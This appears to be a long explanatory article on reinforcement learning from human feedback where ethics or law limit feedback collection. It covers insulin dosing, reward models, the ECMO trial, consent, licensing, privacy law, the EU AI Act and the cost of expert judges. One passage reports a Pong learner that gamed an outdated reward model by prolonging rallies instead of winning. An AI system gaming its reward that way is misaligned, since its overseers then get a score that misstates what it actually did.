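# Human feedback for reinforcement learning when ethics or law restrict the task

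## How a reinforcement learner is taught by people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system gets better at a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the action, and shifts towards actions that score higher. In the standard case, a programmer writes the formula for the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the system's behaviour instead, because nobody knows how to write a formula for the task. This method is best known for helping to train the large language models behind chatbots, but engineers have also used it on robots and in games.

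In medicine, legal work or driving, ethics or law may forbid the learner from trying an action, limit who may judge the attempt, or restrict what anyone may see and keep of the record. A task under any of these limits is a constrained task, and human teaching for it tends to be scarce and expensive.

### The dosing example

A reinforcement learner can recommend drug doses for hospital patients, such as how much insulin to give someone in intensive care each hour on the first day after heart surgery. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a research system that does this, called GLUCOSE, and describe it in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) recounts attempts to use the same approach for sedatives, heparin and drugs that raise blood pressure.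 Insulin is a good example because both too little and too much can cause harm. Surgery raises blood sugar, even in patients without diabetes, and high blood sugar is associated with infection, kidney injury and death. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar too far, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, harm the brain and kill. The acceptable range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre.

The state is what the system knows about the patient when it makes a decision. For GLUCOSE, that means more than 70 measurements every hour, including past sugar readings, other drugs and whether the patient is on a ventilator. The action is the dose. The policy is the rule the learner uses to choose an action in each situation, so here it uses the patient's chart to choose a dose. The sliding scale that most hospitals use is also a policy, but a crude one, because it gives every patient with the same sugar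 reading the same dose. The reward is the number that scores each step. A simple version would give 1 for an hour inside the band and 0 for an hour outside it.

The learner's target is the return, which adds up the rewards over a whole course of treatment. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(s_h,a_h)$$

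where τ is the sequence of states and actions, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step *h*, *H* is the number of steps, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, three hours that go in, out, in the band are worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The sum matters because a large dose can fix this hour's reading and cause a dangerous low two hours later.

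Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. A system that always gave the dose with the best record so far would never find out that a smaller one works better. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) reports that learning a task as simple as moving a simulated two-jointed arm takes more than 2.5 million samples on average. At one dose an hour, that many decisions would take over 100,000 patient-days. The figure doesn't transfer exactly to insulin, but it gives a rough sense of how much trial and error would be needed on a ward.

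### Outcome feedback and teaching feedback

A reinforcement learner can receive two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is what happens after an action, such as the next blood sugar reading, an infection, or a discharge home, and no teacher has to produce it. Teaching feedback is what a person tells or shows the learner about how to act.

Outcome feedback is often the better choice where it is plentiful, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count and how much. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* reports that one line of earlier sedation studies rewarded stable vital signs and good ventilation, but none of them explicitly included survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) attributes the difficulty of this decision to the many dimensions of clinical outcomes, which is one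 reason to ask clinicians which course of treatment they think went better.

Getting outcome feedback on a new dose requires giving that dose to a patient. An expert can instead give an opinion on a dose that nobody has received, but this takes the expert's time, and the opinion is partly a forecast that may be wrong.

### Four ways to teach

In a demonstration, the teacher does the task. For insulin, a doctor reads the chart and writes down the dose she would give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the learner to imitate, which doesn't depend on the learner's behaviour and which researchers generally assume is the best the teacher knows. Demonstrating is demanding because the teacher has to produce the right behaviour from scratch. Desman and colleagues had two endocrinologists choose hourly doses for 20 patients, though they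 used the answers to evaluate GLUCOSE, not to train it. The two doctors could also see the whole day's chart, including later blood sugar readings, which a doctor at the bedside can't see. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner that copies has trouble surpassing its teacher, that many different goals can explain the same demonstrations, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

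In an intervention, the teacher watches the learner act and takes over when it is about to go wrong. She must therefore see the state and the proposed action in time, and know a better action. The learner receives a correction, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes as relative feedback because it refers directly to behaviour the teacher has observed. Formally, a correction is a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that the teacher prefers ξ + Δξ to ξ. Goecks notes that interventions take less of the teacher's input than demonstrating everything and can prevent catastrophes, but that learning is slower and less stable because the learner has to come across good behaviours itself.

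Doctors already work this way with dosing software. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran a five-day trial of an insulin system on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the system's recommendations. The other 9.8% were occasions for an intervention, because a doctor had seen the recommendation and decided against it.

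Rating requires less of the teacher, who scores one piece of behaviour after the fact, either as good or bad or on a scale from one to five. Goecks points out that she only needs to understand the goal, so she can rate things she could not do herself. In the GLUCOSE study, two senior intensive-care doctors scored nine sets of doses for each of 20 patients on safety, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing where each plan came from. A single score has no fixed reference point, so two doctors can score the same plan differently, and a teacher who has watched the learner improve may mark down behaviour she praised earlier.

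When a teacher compares two behaviours and picks the better one, each gives the teacher a reference point for judging the other. Wang and colleagues had three experts choose between the system's plan and the treating physician's plan for the same cases, and the experts picked the system's 64.2% of the time (65.8% when they reviewed the cases again). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. But a single comparison conveys very little information, so a learner needs many of them.

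Comparing two outputs is not always easier than scoring them, though it is widely assumed to be. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Heidelberg University, 2019), Stefan Riezler reported a translation study in which raters agreed with one another more on a five-point scale than on pairwise choices. The researchers could adjust the scores for each rater's habitual harshness or leniency and drop raters who contradicted themselves, whereas pairwise choices worked poorly when two translations were about equally good or equally bad. Two insulin plans that differ by one unit would probably be hard to compare for the same reason, so the finding from simulated robots may not hold on a hospital ward.

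### How comparisons become a reward

Kaufmann and colleagues explain that having a person set the reward after every action rarely works because it takes far too much effort, training stalls while the system waits for an answer, and people struggle to give consistent numbers. The usual solution is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is. The person judges only a small sample of behaviour, and the learner then trains against the reward model as often as needed.

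Turning "I prefer A" into a number takes a bridge, and the standard one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose the reward model gives behaviour A a total of $R_A$ and behaviour B a total of $R_B$, each summed over all the steps. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If the totals for two insulin plans are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the doctor prefers the first plan, because $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$.

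After the doctor chooses a plan, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to her choice. If she picks the first plan, to which the model gave 73%, the penalty is 0.31. If she picks the second, to which it gave 27%, the penalty is 1.31, about four times as much. Training adjusts the model to minimize the sum of these penalties over all the comparisons, which raises the predicted reward of whatever she keeps choosing. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% to 71% and keep any prediction from exceeding 95%.

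Only the gap between the totals matters, so plans worth 12 and 11 also give 73%. Comparisons can therefore rank two plans without showing whether either is safe. If a doctor has to choose between two dangerous plans, her choice does not show that they are dangerous, but a rating of "unsafe" would.

### Why it was cheap in 2017

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled this up to modern neural networks. They ran three processes at once. In the first, the learner acted in a simulated world and trained on the predicted rewards. The second cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from the learner's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward model to the person's answers as they came in. The person could call a tie, or discard the pair by clicking "can't tell".

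On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one that could see the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. With human judges, the learner never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The paper's introduction gives the human time as fifteen minutes to five hours per task, but its experiments section gives the minimum as thirty minutes. Five hours at the American minimum wage came to about $36. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

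Those results deserve their fame, but each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers themselves, rather than lay people, also did the judging for two of the robotics tasks and for the backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports a negative result that matters more for constrained tasks than its successes do. When all the comparisons were collected at the start and the learner then trained alone, it found behaviour that the reward model had never learned to judge. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. The paper concludes that judging has to continue while the learner changes. But new judgements require new behaviour, which has to be tried on someone or something.

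In a simulator, a learner can fail without doing harm. A quarter of the robotics comparisons came from a policy with random settings, so the judges were watching robots flail. The equivalent on a hospital ward would be giving patients random doses of insulin. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that learning from human feedback has worked well mostly where interaction takes few resources and carries little risk.

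The contractors also needed no qualifications. They got a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, an instruction to play the game for five minutes before giving feedback. Judging insulin doses takes a qualified expert, meaning someone with the training and, where the law requires it, the licence. Experience affects accuracy even among doctors. In Wang and colleagues' study, junior physicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.46 units on average, and senior physicians' doses by 0.95.

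A company can send a clip of Pong to any contractor with a browser, because the clip contains no personal information. But anyone judging a dose needs to see the chart, which includes the patient's age, diagnoses and laboratory results. Desman and colleagues list American health-privacy law among the hurdles to using GLUCOSE in practice.

Finally, the 2017 judges could see the result straight away. They answered in three to five seconds, under instructions to count only what they saw happen in the clip. In the dosing example, some feedback also comes quickly, since a new sugar reading arrives within the hour. But an infection or a failing kidney can take days to show, and a judge who followed the same rule would approve a dose that looks fine at two o'clock and sends the patient's sugar dangerously low at four.

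## What ethics and law forbid when feedback is collected

Some rules limit what a finished system may do, and others limit how people may gather feedback while it learns. A task can be subject to either kind without the other, and only the second kind makes it a constrained task. An advertising system must not publish false claims, but its developer can let it draft thousands of false slogans in private and hire anyone to mark them, because no customer reads them. A system that transcribes consultations between doctors and patients does have a constrained task, because its developer can't play the recordings to just any contractor, even though no special rule limits what an accurate transcript may contain.

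Insulin dosing is subject to rules about which doses are safe and rules about how feedback may be collected, and the two are easy to confuse. A programmer can cap the dose at a safe maximum, but the cap doesn't determine whether the learner may experiment on patients with lower doses. To collect feedback on a dose, someone needs permission to give it, to judge it, to see the patient's chart, and to keep the chart and train on it. These permissions come from different sources, and a developer who lacks one may be unable to go ahead.

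### Permission to act

In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule governs research on people that most federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Under this definition, a doctor who adjusts insulin to help her patient is not doing research. Developers who let a learner vary the dose across patients to get results they can use elsewhere are doing research, even if a doctor might have chosen each dose.

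Before a study starts, an institutional review board (a committee that vets research on people) must find that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Each patient, or someone with legal authority to decide for the patient, must also give informed consent. The board can waive consent only if several conditions are met, including that the study carries no more than minimal risk. Reading old charts often meets that condition, but giving random doses of insulin in intensive care would not. A company that funds its own study may fall outside the Common Rule, but the Food and Drug Administration has similar requirements for trials of medical devices, whoever pays.

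These rules allow exploration where mistakes do little harm. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of computer help during an exercise-prescription task. Unhelpful help could lead a participant to answer a question wrongly, but the error did not affect anyone's health.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, is the main international statement of research ethics. It requires an ethics committee to approve a study before it begins, and it puts the rights and interests of participants before producing knowledge. It also requires researchers, with limited exceptions, to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They could not give a ward patient random doses of insulin, because a proven alternative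 exists.

Under Article 2(8), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for such testing when the Act classes the system as high-risk.

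Under Article 60, the developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. People suitably qualified in the field must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Article 61 also requires participants' consent, which must be "freely-given" and informed (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 61*). Participants can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged.

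Because of its reversal condition, Article 60 seems to fit a learner that advises a doctor much better than one that controls an insulin pump. A doctor can disregard a recommendation to inject six units of insulin, but she can't take back six units that a pump has already delivered. She can give glucose, which treats the effect without undoing the dose.

Until this summer, Article 60's testing rules covered only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended them to AI in products covered by a group of existing safety laws, including medical devices. The separate rules on clinical investigations of devices still apply, so a developer may need approval under both regimes. The wider testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according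 to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main duties on high-risk systems, which the tests are meant to check, take effect at least sixteen months later because the same amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Equipoise and the ECMO trial

Consent alone doesn't make it ethical to give a patient a treatment that doctors know to be worse. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that anyone in a randomized trial may receive the treatment that turns out to be inferior, and that the prevailing justification for this risk is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman gave the standard account in 1987, defining clinical equipoise as "an honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians about the preferred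 treatment" (quoted in *Artificial womb technology and clinical translation*). A doctor with a strong hunch may still enrol patients, as long as her profession is divided.

A trial in Michigan tested this idea severely. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) studied newborns with failing lungs who had at least an 80% chance of dying on ordinary treatment. The new treatment was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine draws blood from the baby, adds oxygen and returns it, so that the lungs can rest. The team had already used it on 55 dying patients, of whom 56% survived. They felt obliged to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly life-saving treatment from half the babies.

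Their solution was a rule called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign the treatment it represents and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby survives, or for the other treatment if the baby dies. Once they have added ten balls for one treatment, they stop drawing and every later baby gets that treatment.

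The first baby drew ECMO and survived, which left two ECMO balls to one for conventional treatment. The second baby had a one-in-three chance of drawing conventional treatment, drew it, and died. That death raised the odds for the third baby to three to one in favour of ECMO. Every later draw also came up ECMO, and every baby who received it survived to leave hospital. The draws ended after ten babies, as the rule required, and two more babies received ECMO without a draw. In total, eleven babies received ECMO and one received conventional treatment.

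So lopsided a result was always fairly likely. If ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails, the urn holds *k* ECMO balls and one conventional ball when baby number *k* arrives, so

$$P(\text{baby } k \text{ gets conventional treatment})=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Over ten babies, that gives an average of two patients on conventional treatment and a 1 in 11 chance of none. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better. With three pairs, on the same assumptions, the average rises to 3.1 and the chance of no patient on conventional treatment falls to about 2%.

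The urn is a very small reinforcement learner with two actions and survival as its reward, and it explores less as evidence accumulates. It also protected babies. An even split of the twelve babies would have put six on conventional treatment, and about five of those would have died at the 90% death rate the researchers expected.

The design limited what the trial could establish. A single death can't show how often babies died on conventional treatment, so the case for ECMO rested on the hospital's older records and on the claim that the entry criteria picked out babies who would otherwise die. As a rough check that ignores the changing odds of assignment, suppose that one of the twelve babies was going to die whatever the doctors did. The chance that this baby would also be the only one on conventional treatment is 1 in 12, or about 8%, which is too high to rule out luck by the usual 5%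 standard. The researchers pointed out that by November 1984 all 19 babies who met the criteria and received ECMO had survived, while all five who went without it had died. But only one of those five had been randomly assigned to conventional treatment. The team had excluded two others, including a baby with Down syndrome, because of conditions it considered incompatible with a normal quality of life, so the two groups differed in more than their treatment.

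The reward was also narrow, because a rule that adapts quickly needs outcomes that arrive quickly. A baby counted as a success in the urn if its lungs recovered, which was usually known within days. Three of the eleven survivors later died, one of them at 18 months after a brain haemorrhage that happened on ECMO, and at least four children showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems.

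The consent procedure caused trouble as well. The researchers asked parents for consent only after the draw, and only if the baby had drawn ECMO, so nobody asked the parents of the baby on conventional treatment whether he could take part. Bartlett and colleagues argued that this spared distraught families a choice they couldn't fully understand and might later blame themselves for, and the university's review board approved it. It is hard to square with the Common Rule's waiver as it stands, because a trial in which most untreated babies die is not a minimal-risk study. (American rules do have a separate exception for some emergency research, which requires researchers to consult the community beforehand.)

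*Pediatric ECMO Research* reports that a second adaptive trial, with 29 babies, caused a similar controversy over allocation and consent. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, the trial's statistician, James Ware, accepted that ordinary randomization would have produced stronger evidence, but thought it wrong to keep randomizing babies once the results strongly favoured one treatment. Because doctors still disagreed about how to read the evidence, British researchers ran the larger *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) with ordinary randomization. In that trial, 54 of the 92 babies in the conventional group died, compared with 30 of the 93 referred for ECMO. Elbourne (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant*, pooled four trials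 and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%.

The Michigan team was right about ECMO, but their trial's evidence was too weak to persuade enough of their colleagues. The British babies who received conventional treatment a decade later were arguably among those harmed as a result.

How much a continuously learning system may explore depends largely on how long equipoise lasts. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* distinguishes two views. On the first, equipoise is disturbed as soon as results favour a treatment, so researchers must immediately shift the odds towards it. On the second, early data don't create such an immediate duty. A learner updates its estimates after every patient, so under the first view it could hardly explore. If equipoise means disagreement among experts, the learner could explore doses that qualified experts still dispute. That range would often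 be narrow, given how close the senior physicians in Wang and colleagues' study came to the expert panel. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* argues that adaptive designs strain the concept of equipoise so much that ethics committees need other tools as well.

### Permission to judge

American states forbid people to practise medicine without a licence. In California, for example, someone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a valid licence commits an offence. Rule 5.5 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, similarly forbids lawyers to practise where they aren't authorized to, or to help anyone else do so.

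Licensing laws regulate practice, which is narrower than judgement. An unlicensed person who says that the dose in a two-year-old chart was too high is not treating anyone, but she is practising medicine if she overrides a current patient's dose. The licence therefore matters most for interventions and for demonstrations on real patients, and much less for ratings and comparisons of past cases.

A licence is also usually valid in only one state or country. A developer could ask doctors in ten countries to compare recorded insulin plans, but most of them could not lawfully take over from the learner when it is treating a patient in Ohio.

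Even where the law lets anyone give an opinion, a developer has good reason to ask a qualified expert, since an unqualified judge may be wrong. Woodman and Mangoni (2023), in *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, link the high cost of labelling data to the need for qualified people. However, Article 60 requires suitably qualified people to oversee real-world tests in Europe.

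### Permission to see

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals and insurers use or disclose identifiable health information only for listed purposes. Treatment is one of them, so the doctor on the ward can read a patient's chart without special permission. Research usually requires the patient's written authorization or a waiver from a review board or privacy board. An endocrinologist in another city whom a developer pays to compare doses is not treating the patient, so she needs an authorization or a waiver even though she is a licensed doctor.

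The developer can avoid the problem by removing whatever identifies the patient. Under HIPAA, the hospital can remove 18 listed types of identifier, including names, most geographical detail and all dates except the year, provided it doesn't know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a suitable expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. An hourly dosing record remains reasonably useful after the first method, because a judge needs to know how many hours after surgery a reading was taken, not the date. A doctor's free-text notes are much harder to clean and may contain the detail that explains the dose.

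In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data, which includes looking at it, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care by people under a duty of secrecy, and scientific research that has a basis in law and suitable safeguards. Replacing the name on a patient's chart with a code doesn't by itself take the chart outside the GDPR. The European Union's July amendments let more developers and users of AI process sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias and only where strictly necessary, so they don't give developers a general right to show charts to paid judges.

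Lawyers face a broader restriction. Model Rule 1.6 forbids them to reveal information relating to the representation of a client unless the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is implicitly authorized to carry out the work, or a listed exception applies. The rule covers everything a lawyer learns in connection with the case, including facts that aren't especially secret, whereas attorney–client privilege protects only certain communications from disclosure in court.

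### Permission to keep and train

Someone who may lawfully look at a record may have no right to store it, send it to a developer or train a model on it. Article 5 of the GDPR requires an organization to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. The organization must also keep the data in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. The regulation treats further processing for scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, but a company improving a commercial product can't assume that its work counts as scientific research.

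HIPAA lets a hospital use patients' charts without authorization for its own quality improvement, but not if the main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. An outside company that handles charts for the hospital may use them only as its contract and the HIPAA Privacy Rule allow. So permission to run a dosing system on a hospital's patients does not automatically include permission to train the next version on their outcomes.

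Under Article 60, a participant who withdraws from a real-world test can demand the immediate and permanent deletion of her personal data, but her withdrawal doesn't undo what the developer has already done lawfully. It is much less clear what happens to a policy already trained on her data. European data-protection authorities decided in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to assess each case. Techniques for limiting what a model retains may help.

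Europe also offers a supervised alternative called a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority and a developer agree on a plan for building and testing a system. Each member state must take part in at least one by 2 August 2027, and the law expressly includes training among a sandbox's purposes. In some cases, a developer can reuse personal data in the sandbox that was collected for another purpose. But this processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. Under that condition, a learner could study a patient's past readings but could not use the results to set her next dose, a step that ordinary reinforcement learning depends on.

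The GDPR may change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Act changes, but the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes became law.

### Advice to a real client

Suppose a law firm wants to train a system on the advice the firm gives to tenants facing eviction. The system drafts a letter, a lawyer corrects it, and the correction becomes feedback for training the system.

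If a licensed lawyer reads each draft and takes responsibility for what the tenant receives, the firm probably has permission to act, because the lawyer gives the advice. The system may explore by trying an unusual argument in a draft, but the lawyer owes this tenant competent representation and can't send a weak argument to see how the landlord's side responds. Legal practice also has no general counterpart to the review board, which could weigh a risk to one client against the knowledge it would bring to others. The system therefore gets plenty of corrections from the lawyer but hardly any feedback on how the rejected drafts would have worked.

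Seeing and keeping the case material is the harder problem. The lawyer already knows the facts, but an outside rater doesn't, and Rule 1.6 bars the lawyer from simply forwarding the file. In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in Formal Opinion 512 that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting case information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter, if the tool's later output could reveal that information. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. A tenant who fears losing her home may also feel unable to refuse, which weakens her consent.

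The comments to Rule 1.6 also allow a lawyer to discuss a case as a hypothetical, as long as there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could work out who the client is. The firm could therefore change the facts of each case before sending it to the raters. But small facts often decide legal outcomes, and changing a date can make a valid eviction notice invalid.

### A learning car on a public road

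A car that learns in traffic has a safety driver who watches the road and takes over when the car is about to make a mistake. She holds an ordinary driving licence and has usually had extra training, so she can easily get permission to judge the car's driving. She has agreed to take part, but the pedestrians and other drivers around her have not.

Informed consent works badly for people near a car being tested on the road. Article 61 of the AI Act requires consent from the "subjects" of a test, defined as the people who participate in it, and it isn't obvious that someone crossing the street participates. If she does, road testing is practically impossible, because nobody can get informed consent from everyone on a street. Otherwise, the rule gives no say to the people the car might hit.

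The July amendments address cars separately. Under the new Article 60a, which covers products such as motor vehicles, each member state can decide whether to allow real-world testing outside a sandbox. A state that does must adopt a framework with a mandatory testing plan, governance arrangements and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The framework must include most of the Article 60 conditions, such as consent from subjects. The omitted conditions include registration of the test in an EU database and the requirement that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Omitting the second is realistic, because a collision cannot be reversed. Under Article 60a, the purpose of these tests is to check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. It is unclear whether a state could use the article to approve a car that is still changing its policy,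 and a sandbox looks like the safer legal basis.

Public authorities thus decide on behalf of bystanders, through permits, insurance requirements and traffic law. This arrangement failed in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking away. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, which shows that a teacher can be held criminally liable for a learner's mistake.

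### Imagery that nobody may produce or hold

Developers want to know whether an image generator will produce sexual abuse imagery of children, so that they can prevent it. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make or possess such an image, including a realistic computer-generated one. Testing the generator by requesting these images and judging the results is therefore unlawful at every stage. Consent and ethics approval don't make it lawful, because neither a participant nor a review board can permit a crime, and experts aren't exempt because of their qualifications.

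Only legislation can create an exception. In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would allow authorized bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection organizations, to test whether models can produce this material. Testers are protected from prosecution only once the legislation and any regulations it depends on are in force, and only while they stay within their authorization.

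The European Union took a different approach in July. From 2 December 2026, its amendments ban AI systems that generate this imagery, as well as systems that could foreseeably generate it and lack adequate safeguards. According to Recital 13, in the regulation's introductory explanatory text, the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies, where national law gives the tester a defence. A recital can guide a court but doesn't create a defence by itself, so testers still depend on the criminal law of their own country. The recital covers assessing a system, but nothing in it permits a developer to keep the results as training data.

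### The harm of withholding a better system

Critics of these restrictions can point out that delay also harms people, and that a review board that takes a year to approve a study doesn't see the patients who die in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that used the records of 5,565 patients with sepsis to learn hourly blood sugar targets. The study estimated that deaths within 90 days would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors kept patients within those targets. If that is right, 63 of every thousand patients under existing treatment die avoidably. Existing treatment is also not especially well founded, since the paper reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomized trials.

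The reply from research ethics is that nobody yet knows whether the system is better. The sepsis estimate came from simulated courses of treatment based on old records, and no patient had followed the policy. Liu and colleagues report that the vast majority of randomized trials in critical care find no benefit, and many of those treatments must have looked promising beforehand. For example, an American trial in adults in the 1970s found survival of 9.5% with ECMO and 8.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Ethics in extracorporeal life support* counts four randomized trials of ECMO in adults with respiratory failure, of which only one showed a clear advantage. Doctors who gave ECMO to adults on the strength of the newborn results would have exposed very sick people to the risk of bleeding for an uncertain gain. *CESAR*, a later British trial in adults, took the newborn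 trial as its model but argued that equipoise still existed for its own patients.

Equipoise also limits how long anyone may withhold a treatment. When the evidence becomes conclusive, the Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to consider whether to continue, change or stop the study, and the better treatment should then become the standard. The reply therefore justifies a properly run trial, but not a hospital's refusal to run one or a slow approval process for a low-risk study. The objection seems right in those two cases.

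Equipoise also explains less about confidentiality. It explains why a patient may have to wait for an unproven dose, but not why a qualified expert shouldn't read an old chart, since reading it can't change what happened to the patient. Restrictions on seeing and keeping records rest on privacy, and on the worry that people will tell their doctors and lawyers less if strangers may later read what they said. These concerns must be weighed against the interests of future patients whom a better-trained system might help. The strength of those patients' claim depends partly on how well a developer can learn from a record without exposing the person in it.

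## What a qualified expert's judgement costs

A developer who has all the necessary permissions still has to pay for the experts' time. The cost of a set of judgements is

$$C = F + N\times\frac{m}{60}\times w\times k$$

where *F* is the fixed cost of getting started (ethics approval, contracts and access to data), *N* is the number of items to judge, *m* is the minutes each one takes, *w* is the hourly pay, and *k* is the number of experts who judge each item. A developer may want more than one, because qualified experts often disagree.

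As an illustration, the table estimates what a developer would pay for 10,000 comparisons between pairs of insulin plans, at five minutes each and excluding fixed costs, at two hourly rates. The lower rate, $31, is the average for AI trainers of all kinds, according to job-site data that Mercor compiled and the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train AI systems. The higher rate, $180, is the most that its *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* lists for specialists in internal medicine, emergency medicine and cardiology. For contrast, the first row shows the cost of the same number of comparisons at the speed and pay of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments.

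| Judges | Time per comparison | Hourly pay | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors in 2017 | 5 seconds | $7.25 | 14 | $100 |
| General AI trainers | 5 minutes | $31 | 833 | $26,000 |
| One physician per item | 5 minutes | $180 | 833 | $150,000 |
| Three physicians per item | 5 minutes | $180 | 2,500 | $450,000 |

The bottom row costs about 4,500 times as much as the top one. Time accounts for a factor of 60, higher pay for 25, and the extra physicians for 3. The five minutes are an assumption, and if a doctor needed ten to read the chart and both plans, the last figure would be $900,000.

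Fixed costs matter most in small projects. If they came to $50,000 (an invented figure), they would add $5 to each of 10,000 comparisons, but $100 to each of 500. A method that needs fewer expert comparisons therefore cuts the total cost by a smaller percentage than it cuts the number of comparisons.

The buyer also pays the recruiter. Fortune (2025) reports that Mercor's first client paid $500 a week for a software developer, and that Mercor passed roughly 70% of this on to the developer. Sacra, an investment-research firm, puts the contractors' share of Mercor's gross revenue at 60–70%. At those shares, $450,000 in physicians' pay would cost the buyer between $640,000 and $750,000.

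### How long a judgement takes

Comparisons take much less time than some other work that AI companies buy. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language report that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a retail specialist who had to write requests that an AI model would fail. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At $180 an hour, a task that took three and a half hours would cost $630, against $15 for a five-minute comparison.

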